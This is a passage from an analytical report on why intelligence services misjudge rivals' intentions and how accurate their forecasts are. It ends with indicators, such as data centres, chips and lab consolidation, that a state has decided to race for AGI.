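Jeremiah's diagnosis is plausible, but India's record offers a rival explanation. Indian governments had come close to testing in 1982 or 1983, in 1995 and in 1996, and in 1997 the scientists prepared devices but did not get permission to test them. An analyst who expected India to hold back a fifth time was reasoning from India's behaviour, not America's. Richelson suggests that India's decision not to test in 1995, after American pressure, may have helped convince analysts that it would not test. Other governments that Jeremiah consulted had not expected the tests either.

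India also hid its preparations better than before. In late 1995 US satellites had detected activity at the test site, though Burr (2013) reports that the photographs were "as clear as mud". The US protest gave India some idea of what the satellites could see. In 1998 the Indians avoided work that satellites would easily detect, and told few people about the plan. Jeremiah said the surprise was "about equal" parts American failure and Indian success.

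The United States was not watching the site closely. It monitored the site regularly but not constantly, and Jeremiah said that one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. When he had ten analysts study the files for about five days, they could piece together signs that something was going on, but these were weak evidence of a test because similar activity had been taking place there for years. Detecting a test had also been a low priority before the surprise of 1974. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, officials who reviewed that surprise found that there had been "no sense of urgency" about finding out whether India was preparing a test.

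Jeremiah and Fair both doubt that a warning in 1998 would have let Washington stop India's tests. Fair complains that the United States had no plan for what to do next, particularly about Pakistan, which tested its own bombs later that month.

### The causes side by side

The table shows how much each of the five explanations of surprise contributed to the main misjudgments. "Main" marks a leading cause, "part" a contributing one, and a dash one that had little or no effect. The last column shows what, if anything, the estimators projected onto their rival. Historians could reasonably dispute several entries.

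| Misjudgment | Too little evidence | Wrong expectations | Deception | Truth blocked | Not yet decided | Mirror imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin on the German attack, 1941 | Part | Main | Main | Main | – | In part: way of deciding |
| US on Japan's choice of war, 1941 | Part | Main | – | – | Part | Values |
| US on the raid on Hawaii, 1941 | Main | Part | – | Part | – | – |
| US on the German bomb, 1942–44 | Part | Main | – | Part | – | Odds |
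| US on the first Soviet and Chinese bombs, 1949 and 1964 | Part | Main | – | – | – | – |
| US on missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Part | Main | Part | Part | – | In part: odds |
| US on a Soviet Moon landing, 1963 | Part | Part | – | Part | Main | – |
| Israel and the US on Egypt, 1973 | – | Main | Part | Part | – | Values |
| Moscow on American war plans, 1981–83 | Part | Main | – | Main | – | In part: way of deciding |
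| Britain on the Falklands, 1982 | Part | Part | Part | – | Main | – |
| US on Soviet fears, 1984 | Part | Main | – | – | – | In part: odds |
| US on Kuwait, 1990 | – | Main | – | – | Part | – |
| Western governments on Iraq's crash effort, 1990 | Main | – | Part | – | – | – |
| US on India's tests, 1998 | Part | Main | Part | – | – | Values and way of deciding |
| France and Germany on Ukraine, 2022 | – | Main | – | – | Part | Odds |
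| Israel on Hamas, 2023 | – | Main | Part | Main | – | In part: values |

Wrong expectations are a main cause in twelve of the sixteen rows, partly because almost any mistaken forecast of a choice involves a wrong expectation of some kind. Mirror imaging is a narrower explanation that appears in ten rows, and in five of those it explains only part of the error.

Japan is the clearest case of mirror imaging, because American officials soundly judged its chances of winning a war and misjudged only how its leaders valued peace on American terms.

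Before the Cuban missile crisis, analysts assumed Khrushchev shared their certainty that Washington would not tolerate the missiles, but much of their argument rested on past Soviet practice. Davis adds a motive missing from the estimate. Khrushchev apparently thought that defying American warnings was less dangerous to his own position than refusing his generals, who wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons. Egypt's Anwar Sadat was likewise convinced that he would lose power if he did not risk a war in 1973. Analysts who weigh only the state's gains and losses will miss a leader's fear of losing power.

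Both sides did some mirror imaging in the war scare of 1983. American officials found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders were afraid, and Soviet officers may have interpreted NATO's exercise according to their own doctrine. But American analysts also had little information about the Politburo, and the KGB's demand for alarming reports distorted the intelligence that reached Soviet leaders.

Other causes contributed more than mirror imaging to the Soviet failure to anticipate the German attack in 1941. Stalin's belief that Germany would issue an ultimatum was partly mirror imaging, but German deception reinforced it, and his subordinates were too afraid to correct him.

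### Objections to the diagnosis

It is easy to blame mirror imaging after a forecast of a rival's choice has failed. The rival has usually done something the analyst thought unwise, so a critic can always say that the analyst relied on his own idea of what was wise. Supporting the charge requires evidence from before the event that he reasoned this way. Hornbeck's memoranda provide it for Japan. The best evidence for 1973 is Richard Shryock's syllogism about rational men, although he wrote it down later. There is less evidence for India. The CIA paper of April 1998 hardly discussed a test, so Jeremiah had to infer the assumptions behind that omission, and he did so after the outcome was known.

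Analysts also resent the charge of mirror imaging, and Davis thinks they have some justification. Many of those who misjudged Khrushchev had spent years studying how Soviet leaders thought. Kent later asked four of the government's most senior Soviet specialists, including the former ambassadors George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, what they would have said before the missiles were found. He concluded from their answers that John McCone would not have persuaded them. They knew the Soviet Union far better than McCone did, but that knowledge had not led them to expect the missiles. An analyst who accurately understands a rival's outlook can still be wrong when the rival departs from it.

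The most serious objection is that people who try not to see themselves in a rival may assume the worst of it instead. American forecasters in the 1950s expected Moscow to build every missile it could, and Moscow in the early 1980s was looking for signs of a surprise attack that nobody in Washington had planned. Before the Iraq war of 2003, American analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons of mass destruction. One CIA weapons analyst admitted that he had gone through the evidence expecting to find a case that the weapons existed. Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous, apparently because he feared what Iran might do if it knew he had none. Analysts might have come closer to the truth if they had assumed that he, like other leaders, could be afraid of a neighbour.

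A rule against mirror imaging does not tell an analyst what to assume instead. Many rivals do want to survive, avoid ruin and fight only wars they can win, so that assumption is usually right. Analysts can guard against error by stating separately what they assume the rival values, what odds they think it sees and how they expect it to decide, and by noting which of these assumptions rest on evidence. In April 1998, such a list would have shown that Washington had a published manifesto on one side and little more than diplomatic assurances on the other.

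### Trials of the remedies

The best-tested remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. ACH is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that supports one's existing view. American and British government handbooks recommend ACH.

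Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, compared analysts newly trained in ACH with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. Both groups judged how probable several hypotheses were, in a task where the right answer could be calculated. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across analysts, reduced the typical error by 61 per cent.

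Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how the same fifty analysts had worked. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. The trained analysts were also less likely than the others to use the base rate, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with.

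That last weakness matters for warning. The ACH grid has no place for starting probabilities, so the method can go badly wrong when one hypothesis is much likelier than another from the outset, as peace is than war. In the earlier example, the call-up of reservists counts against peace, so an analyst filling in the grid would lean towards predicting an attack, although the correct probability of one was 14 per cent.

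Newer experiments have not shown a benefit from the standard form of ACH. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and found that those using ACH did no better than those using no technique. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that the standard ACH grid did not reduce confirmation bias, though turning the grid on its side did. In their second study, most of the Dutch military analysts tested showed no such bias to begin with.

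These results are good evidence against using ACH to produce probabilities. They are weaker evidence on whether ACH reduces mirror imaging, because the experimenters supplied the hypotheses and participants did not have to imagine what a foreign leader wanted. ACH might still help by making analysts write down an explanation they would otherwise have left out, such as a limited Egyptian war to force negotiations, but none of these trials tested that. The ACH grid also cannot correct an analyst who uses his own values to decide what counts as evidence against an attack.

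The evidence on red teams, groups told to think like the adversary or argue against the prevailing view, is mostly anecdotal, and some of it is discouraging. Israel had an office for contradicting its analysts when Hamas attacked in 2023. Jeremiah wanted contrarian thinking, but he warned reporters that CIA analysts would say they had already tried it on India and had reached the same answer for a decade.

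One reason may be how agencies write. The anthropologist Rob Johnston conducted 489 interviews for *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2005). He found that analysts most commonly began by brainstorming a little from earlier analysis, which inclined them to confirm it, and that they put more effort into avoiding error than into imagining surprises. A red team whose members come from the same offices and read the same papers may do no better.

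Review can also weaken a dissenting view. Several months before the Berlin Wall opened in 1989, a CIA analyst drafted a paper arguing that the obstacles to German reunification were no longer strong enough to keep it off the agenda. Davis recalls that colleagues each asked for small changes to correct an overstatement or a misreading. A senior reviewer then removed nearly all of the argument from the paper's key judgments, so readers would have had to search the text to find it.

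## How often estimates of intentions are right

The sixteen cases in the previous table are all misjudgments, so they cannot show how often intelligence services are right. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, object that critics judge US agencies by a handful of such cases. The agencies reviewed how analysts wrote their reports and held post-mortems on notable failures, but had no system for checking how many published judgments came true. Most other services do not track their accuracy either, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. The few available counts suggest that analysts are right far more often than the famous cases imply, but very little of this evidence concerns a rival's rare and drastic decisions.

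### Kent's batting average

Between 1955 and 1962, US intelligence agencies compared more than 200 estimates with later events to see how often the estimates were right. *How Good Is Your Batting Average* (Marchio, 2016) reports that the agencies found most of the judgments sound. They gave no percentages, and Marchio could find no common rule for deciding what counted as sound.

Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, reviewed the estimates on the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1957 and found three serious errors. Analysts had not foreseen the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955 or the revolts in Eastern Europe in 1956. Smith thought they had resisted the idea that anything in the Soviet bloc would change.

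In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith (1969) explained why he had given up on a full count of right and wrong judgments. Nearly twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them so easy that a high score would mean little. Some of the others were impossible to check, such as forecasts of how a rival would respond to an action the United States never took. In the 1970s, US officials scored political forecasts for a year, but half of the events never had a clear outcome, and the exercise proved "futile".

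Smith did test one group of forecasts that he thought everyone would consider important, those about major new Soviet weapons. He wrote that in fifteen or twenty years none had appeared without a national estimate forecasting it. But no national estimate forecast the invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, although analysts had written in other papers that both were possible. Forecasts of how many missiles Moscow would build were too high around 1960 and too low later. This pattern makes sense, because a new missile needs years of testing, whereas leaders can change their minds about an invasion or a production target at short notice. However, Smith was defending his own office and chose the list of weapons himself, so the contrast is only suggestive.

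### Fifteen Canadian analysts

The most careful count comes from the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Alan Barnes, who ran its Middle East and Africa division, had his analysts assign a numerical probability to each forecast. As the psychologist David Mandel explained in Policy Options, "very unlikely" meant 10 per cent and "almost certain" meant 90. The numbers appeared only in internal drafts.

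Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts that fifteen analysts made from March 2005 to December 2011. They began with 3,881 judgments and excluded explanations, conditional forecasts, forecasts without a number, forecasts with an unclear outcome and a few others, which left 1,514. Two experts from outside the analysts' division decided whether each event had happened, and agreed on 90 per cent of the fifty forecasts that both checked.

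Ninety-four per cent of the forecasts pointed the right way, meaning that analysts had put the chance above half for events that happened and at half or below for events that did not. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The Canadian average was 0.074. The forecasts accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best academic experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. One press report, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), wrongly gave the 76 per cent as the share of forecasts that were right.

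The analysts were too cautious, especially on harder and more important questions. Events they called likely happened more often than they had estimated, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes suggest this is because analysts must defend their work to sceptical managers and ministers, and so avoid overstatement. Barnes was assessing his own former division, but outsiders helped judge the outcomes, so favouritism is a minor worry.

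*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a larger study, found similar skill. The forecasts that analysts highlighted as key judgments were as accurate as the rest. But Mandel and Barnes could score only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, because the others were worded too imprecisely.

### American reports

The American figures look much worse. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports published between 2012 and 2014 with an internal prediction market on the same questions, where intelligence officers bet points on events. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the number each forecast implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth than the reports'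 were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers had made their own forecasts before reading the reports, which had coloured their interpretations. He also found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. The reports' poor score may therefore show mainly that readers struggle to turn vague wording into numbers. Such wording is still a serious weakness in a report. In the Canadian data, Mandel and Irwin found that accuracy fell substantially when readers relied on their own understanding of words such as "likely".

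| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Answering 50 per cent every time | 0.25 |
| US reports, as the five readers interpreted them | 0.252 |
| US prediction market | 0.188 |
| The readers' own forecasts, after reading the reports | 0.150 |
| Canadian forecasts, counting vague ones as 50 per cent | 0.097 |
| Canadian forecasts with a number and a clear outcome | 0.074 |
| Never expecting an attack, if one follows in 2 per cent of months | 0.02 |

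The last row shows why scores on different sets of questions cannot be compared. Someone who never expects an attack gets the best score in the table without ever giving a warning.

Two other claims have no published method that outsiders could check. According to War on the Rocks, a 2003 review by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, found that US intelligence had called events correctly about three times in four. Marchio quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, as saying that the agency now tracks its judgments and that the results look like baseball fielding percentages. The remark contains no figures, but fielding percentages are usually well above 90 per cent.

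### Routine questions and rare breaks

Nobody has counted how many of these forecasts concerned a rival's choices. The data published with the Government of Canada's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2020) include each forecast's difficulty, importance, time frame and outcome, but not whose decision it was about. In one of the two examples Mandel and Barnes print, the analyst thought it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months.

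Forecasts that war will not break out are usually right, even if the forecaster has no skill. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts 1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues came to him predicting war, and he told them it would not happen. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. He was right in about 96 per cent of the years but missed both world wars.

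The Canadian analysts had real skill, because they told events that happened apart from events that did not. But their questions were unlike questions about surprise attacks. The spread of outcomes implies that either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the events they forecast happened, whereas attacks are rare. Suppose that analysts kept their 94 per cent accuracy, both before attacks and in quiet months, when an attack follows in 2 per cent of months:

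P(attack | forecast of attack) = (0.02 × 0.94) / (0.02 × 0.94 + 0.98 × 0.06) ≈ 0.24

Even then, three of every four warnings would be false alarms. The skill would probably not carry over fully to rare breaks in behavior, since much of it presumably comes from knowing how governments usually behave. In the 2017 study, analysts' near-certain forecasts were worse at separating events from non-events than their less certain ones.

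Some evidence suggests that experts can forecast rare change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. This resembles Smith's finding about weapons, since a nuclear programme takes years and leaves traces. The Canadian scores are good evidence that analysts understand how countries normally behave, but only weak evidence that they would notice when a country was about to behave differently.

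### When a correct warning looks wrong

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If analysts forecast an attack and their government mobilises, the rival may call the attack off, which makes the forecast false. The historian Avi Shlaim, whom Betts quotes, concluded that "successes may be indistinguishable from failures".

The better a government's precautions work, the worse its analysts' record looks, because a correct warning counts as a false alarm if the rival holds back. Suppose analysts issue a hundred warnings of attack, and in fifty cases the rival has really decided to attack. The government takes precautions each time, and in twenty of the fifty cases the rival holds back. Only thirty warnings are then followed by an attack, so the record shows seventy false alarms, although the analysts were wrong about the rival's intentions in only fifty cases.

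The Israeli alert of May 1973 may have been such a case. An Israeli scholar told Betts that General David Elazar, who had thought war more likely than his intelligence officers did, lost credibility when no attack came. In October he felt he could no longer argue effectively against them. The prediction of Russia's 2022 invasion looks like a clear success partly because the warnings failed to stop Putin.

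American reviewers had the same difficulty in less dramatic cases. In 1955 an estimate forecast that Brazil would move further left, but Brazil took a moderate course, partly because the United States decided to give it substantial economic aid. A 1961 review of estimates on India noted that some forecasts may have been good when analysts made them and failed because US policy later changed, perhaps in response to the estimate itself.

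Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. Helene Boatner, who headed the CIA's product evaluation staff in the 1980s, thought that fears of a missile gap had led to an American build-up, and that the Soviet Union responded by expanding its own programmes. Anyone who later compared the old forecasts with the Soviet force would find them less mistaken than they were when analysts wrote them. Only the rival's records can show what it would have done otherwise, and governments rarely open such records soon enough to help score the forecasts.

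### Are failures inevitable?

Betts argues that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent surprise, because the evidence is ambiguous and correcting one error makes another more likely. Before the October 1973 war, US officials disregarded warning signs because analysts had concluded in finished reports that war was unlikely. Before the 1974 Cyprus crisis, they paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. An instruction to trust finished analysis would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

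After the 1973 war, Israeli reformers proposed six changes, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central office for writing estimates. Betts points out that Washington already had a counterpart to each, and American analysts had been surprised too.

He is no more hopeful about worst-case analysis or devil's advocates. Worst-case analysis catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms, which was Kent's objection to it. Devil's advocates soon lose their audience if they object to everything. Critics blame the agencies for missing a threat, then for exaggerating one, and each time the agencies adjust how readily they warn. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong" in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011). Speed and accuracy also conflict. MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, records the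 objection that early warnings are less accurate than late ones but more useful to policymakers.

Betts holds that leaders are more to blame than analysts for the worst failures, since they often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Stalin did so in 1941. The Cuban estimate of 1962 is a counterexample, because the estimate leaders received was wrong, though McCone, the head of the CIA, doubted it.

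With the same evidence, analysts can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, but better evidence can reduce one without increasing the other. In the earlier example of the reservist call-up, a warning was far more reliable when the indicator appeared less often in quiet months, and no more attacks were missed. Two scholars who studied surprises that governments prevented have emphasized this point.

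Ariel Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) compares Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later. By then American codebreakers could read enough of the Japanese naval code to work out that the next target was Midway and roughly when the attack would come. Admiral Chester Nimitz positioned three carriers nearby, and their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers. Levite attributes the different outcome mainly to better evidence, which fits David Kahn's view that Pearl Harbor was a failure to collect intelligence.

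Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) also examines terrorist plots that the authorities broke up. He finds that general warnings rarely lead to action, and that governments prevent attacks when they have precise intelligence about a particular plan and officials who are ready to listen.

Levite and Dahl show that failure is not always inevitable, but the successes they cite are mostly easier cases. At Midway, the United States and Japan were already at war, so Nimitz needed to know where and when Japan would strike, not whether it would choose to fight. Police can arrest plotters once they have names and an address, which they cannot do to a foreign government. Dahl also concedes much of Betts's argument by making success depend on officials being ready to listen. Betts is the better guide to strategic surprise, and Dahl to tactical surprise, where better collection can make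 a large difference.

### Defences that do not need warning

Roberta Wohlstetter's advice from studying Pearl Harbor does not depend on settling this dispute. She ended her 1962 book by urging governments to accept that no source of intelligence, not even broken codes, would remove uncertainty, and to make plans that would work despite it. In a 1965 essay comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, she recommended responses that a government could repeat after every false alarm without committing itself to war.

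In Hawaii this would have meant routinely keeping the aircraft dispersed and the guns ready, whether or not anyone in Washington expected a raid. These precautions would have reduced the damage from any attacker on any date, so an analyst who underrated the danger would have done much less harm.

Constant readiness is expensive and wears out crews and equipment. Governments can afford it only against the few attacks that would hurt them most, so they still have to estimate which those are. A precaution can also alarm the rival. Stalin exaggerated that danger in 1941 when he kept his army off guard. American officials underrated it in 1983 when they doubted that Soviet leaders could really be afraid.

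## Signs that a state has decided to race for AGI

Like developing a new missile, racing for AGI would take years, and it would require computer chips, buildings and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide. But American and Chinese companies are already acquiring all of these for profit, so an analyst who finds a huge new data centre has to judge whether it resulted from a government decision or a company would have built it anyway.

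### What the decision would consist of

A race decision is a government's choice to make reaching AGI before its rivals a national priority and to commit the resources to match. The government would have to want AGI in particular and move chips, power or people from other uses to get it first, so speeches praising AI or a large budget for AI in factories and hospitals would not be enough. It could set up a state laboratory, as the United States did for the atomic bomb, or give companies money and instructions. It could also simply relax planning rules and relieve power shortages for private companies, in which case there might be no single order for a spy to steal.

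In 1942 a plutonium plant meant a weapons programme, because no company was making plutonium for customers. No comparable facility would reveal a race for AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure with few other uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

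The goal is also vaguer than building a bomb, which either explodes or doesn't. The editors of that collection did not ask for a common definition of AGI or of a race, and the contributors did not settle on one. In the spring of 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate the newsletter staged between a believer and a sceptic in early 2025, recounts how the party newspaper, People's Daily, explained the phrase a couple of months later. Its article described AI that can do many tasks and said it was still in its early stages. An American analyst who relied on a translation could have mistaken the Politburo's statement for a decision to race for AGI.

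### The indicators

The table lists seven kinds of evidence that a race decision might produce. The times it gives are rough judgments, except those for data centres, which come from measurement. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which draws on the research institute Epoch AI, gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

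| Indicator | How outsiders observe it | When it would appear after a decision | Innocent explanation | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips bought or diverted | Customs records, chipmakers' output, customers whose orders arrive late | Weeks to months | Firms are stocking up before new export controls | Smuggle chips, or rent them abroad |
| Data centres and their power | Satellite images, permits, orders for turbines and transformers | Months for cleared ground, one to four years for full operation | Customers want more AI services | Use many small sites or existing buildings |
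| Laboratories consolidated under the state | Company registers, the press, staff who leave | Months | A weak firm has sold itself to a stronger one | Keep the company names and direct the firms secretly |
| Budgets | Published budgets, lending by state banks | Up to a year, at the next budget | The state is supporting its chip industry | Use secret budget lines, or spend through companies |
| Researchers who stop publishing or travelling | Journals, conference lists, released models | Weeks for travel, up to a year for papers | Employers want to protect commercial secrets | Keep publishing minor results |
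| Tighter secrecy | New security rules and clearances | Weeks to months | Companies fear spies and hackers | Tighten the rules gradually, before deciding |
| Theft of model weights | Companies' security teams, intelligence services | At any time, even before a decision | Thieves want to sell or copy a product | Work through criminals, or copy a model's answers instead |

Most of these signs would also appear if companies were only competing hard with one another. Suppose that an analyst puts the chance of a race decision at 10 per cent. Suppose also that a record-breaking data centre opens in 90 per cent of years when the government is racing and in 70 per cent of years when it is not. Seeing one should hardly change his mind:

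P(race | record data centre) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.13

Now suppose that a government forces rival laboratories to merge in 40 per cent of years when it is racing, but in only 2 per cent of other years. The analyst will usually see no merger even during a race, but seeing one should change his mind completely:

P(race | forced merger) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.69

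The figures are invented, but they show why an analyst should look for actions a profit-seeking company would not take, such as pooling its chips with a competitor's or taking them away from paying customers. Such actions also show how much priority the state gives to AGI, which intelligence services found hard to judge in earlier crash programmes.

Silence from researchers, which alerted Flyorov in 1942, would be more informative in China than in the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that most leading Chinese models are open-source and that the laboratories publish detailed technical reports, whereas most of the best American models are proprietary. American companies already keep their methods private, so outsiders would see little change if the government ordered them to. If several Chinese laboratories stopped releasing models in the same month, commercial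 motives would be a less convincing explanation.

Tighter secrecy is weak evidence of a decision to race in any country, because every laboratory with something worth stealing has a reason for it. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage, according to Lawfare. The threat of theft is enough to explain that requirement, though a suspicious reader could take it as preparation for a race.

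A report on the security of American data centres, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, proposes another indicator. The report predicts that deliveries of Chinese-made generators and transformers will slow down "mysteriously", which would be a sign that China is diverting them to its own sites. Delivery times can be measured, but they were already long when the report came out, and a trade dispute or a rush of orders would also lengthen them.

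### What a satellite can see

Large data centres are among the easiest of these signs to observe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how to identify them in commercial images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof. Backup generators stand beside it in even rows, cooling towers show large circular fans, and a substation connects the site to the grid. A building of similar size with only lorries around it is probably a warehouse. Images taken over months or years also show the pace of construction, which sometimes differs from what the owner has announced.

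Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data center, and Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and the power they use are all hard to work out from such images. The federation's study accepts this but argues that broad estimates of capacity are possible. It deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. Substations may also be indoors, as in some hot countries, and the power station may be far from the site.

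Epoch's researchers estimate computing capacity from public sources, combining images with permits, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment. In September 2026 their map covered 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Only three of the sites are Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses the data, explains that this reflects what open sources can verify, not where the computers are. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large data centres in China in 2023. That figure includes ordinary data centres, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch's, but it suggests how many places an analyst would have to check.

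American permits also help. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI traced Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, partly through gas turbines that its owner had installed across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger*, on a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, lists images, company disclosures and estimates of chip supply among its sources, but no permits. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch expects the power to double by early 2028 but the computing capacity to rise by only about three-quarters, so an analyst who inferred computing capacity from power alone would overstate its growth.

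If nobody finds a giant Chinese site, that is evidence against a race, and it is stronger the more likely outsiders are to find such a site if it exists. Suppose again that the chance of a race decision is 10 per cent, and that a giant site would go up within two years in 80 per cent of cases if China were racing and 20 per cent if it were not. If outsiders would find such a site only half the time, finding none lowers the chance of a race to about 7 per cent. If they would find it 95 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Intelligence services have better satellites than Epoch does, so their failure to find a site should count for more. In the first months after a decision, neither's failure to find one would count for much, because nobody would have started building.

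Analysts also need to keep updating the baseline they compare new data centres with. Epoch finds that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record computing capacity every seven months. If an analyst in mid-2024 had treated any site with twice the power capacity of the largest then in existence as a sign of a state race, a company's data centre would have triggered a false alarm about ten months later.

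### Getting more from fewer chips

How large a programme looks from outside depends on how much computing it needs, and Chinese laboratories have worked hard to reduce that need. According to Brookings, DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matches OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power, because it processes long texts more selectively. Alibaba stores its models' numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory they need without harming performance. Moonshot, another Chinese company, has used a similar method during training.

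Some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale with its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar complaints. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation, since American AI leaders acknowledge that the Chinese reports contain real innovations. Distillation requires no stolen weights, so a state could gain much of what a theft would provide, and to an analyst the evidence would look like heavy use of a commercial service.

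Efficiency gains could make a race for AGI harder to detect by shrinking the data centres it requires. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, a task that now requires 1,000 megawatts would need about 60 after four years, close to the size at which a site stops standing out. A laboratory could also split training across several sites. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported that researchers at DeepMind had cut the data that distant sites must exchange during training by a factor of 100, so that several modest data centres might do the work of one large one. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that many proposals for controlling AI assume large sites that governments can monitor.

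Both points are sound, but they apply better to a hidden programme than to a fast one. Spreading chips over ten sites does not reduce their number, and a government that believed it was in a race would want both efficient methods and giant sites. Efficient methods let a state reach a given level of capability with a smaller footprint, but a state trying to stay ahead of the United States would probably still build on a scale that satellites could see. The chips would be another trace, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where they end up. Smuggling makes such data less reliable, but Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China made in 2028, its output of AI chips would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

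### The United States seen from outside

A foreign analyst who applied the table to the United States would find several of the signs. The four largest cloud companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 by the time Brookings wrote. Epoch puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks at 1.4 per cent of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of that year, more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. When private companies spend on that scale, an analyst can infer little about what the government has decided from the budget and construction indicators.

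Some official language would also sound like a decision to race. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said in an AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a system does what its makers intend. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the defence act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes both documents.

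The documents concern how fast the armed forces adopt AI that companies have already built. The June memorandum also asks for models from several suppliers, which does not fit a plan to merge the country's laboratories. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) attributes the race to US companies. In September 2025 it described the Trump administration as fairly sceptical of AGI so far, although commissions and prominent think tanks were pressing their proposals for an AGI "Manhattan Project". That description is now more than a year old. Foreign readers could also mistake such proposals for policy, particularly if prominent institutes in their own country publish only advice that the government has approved.

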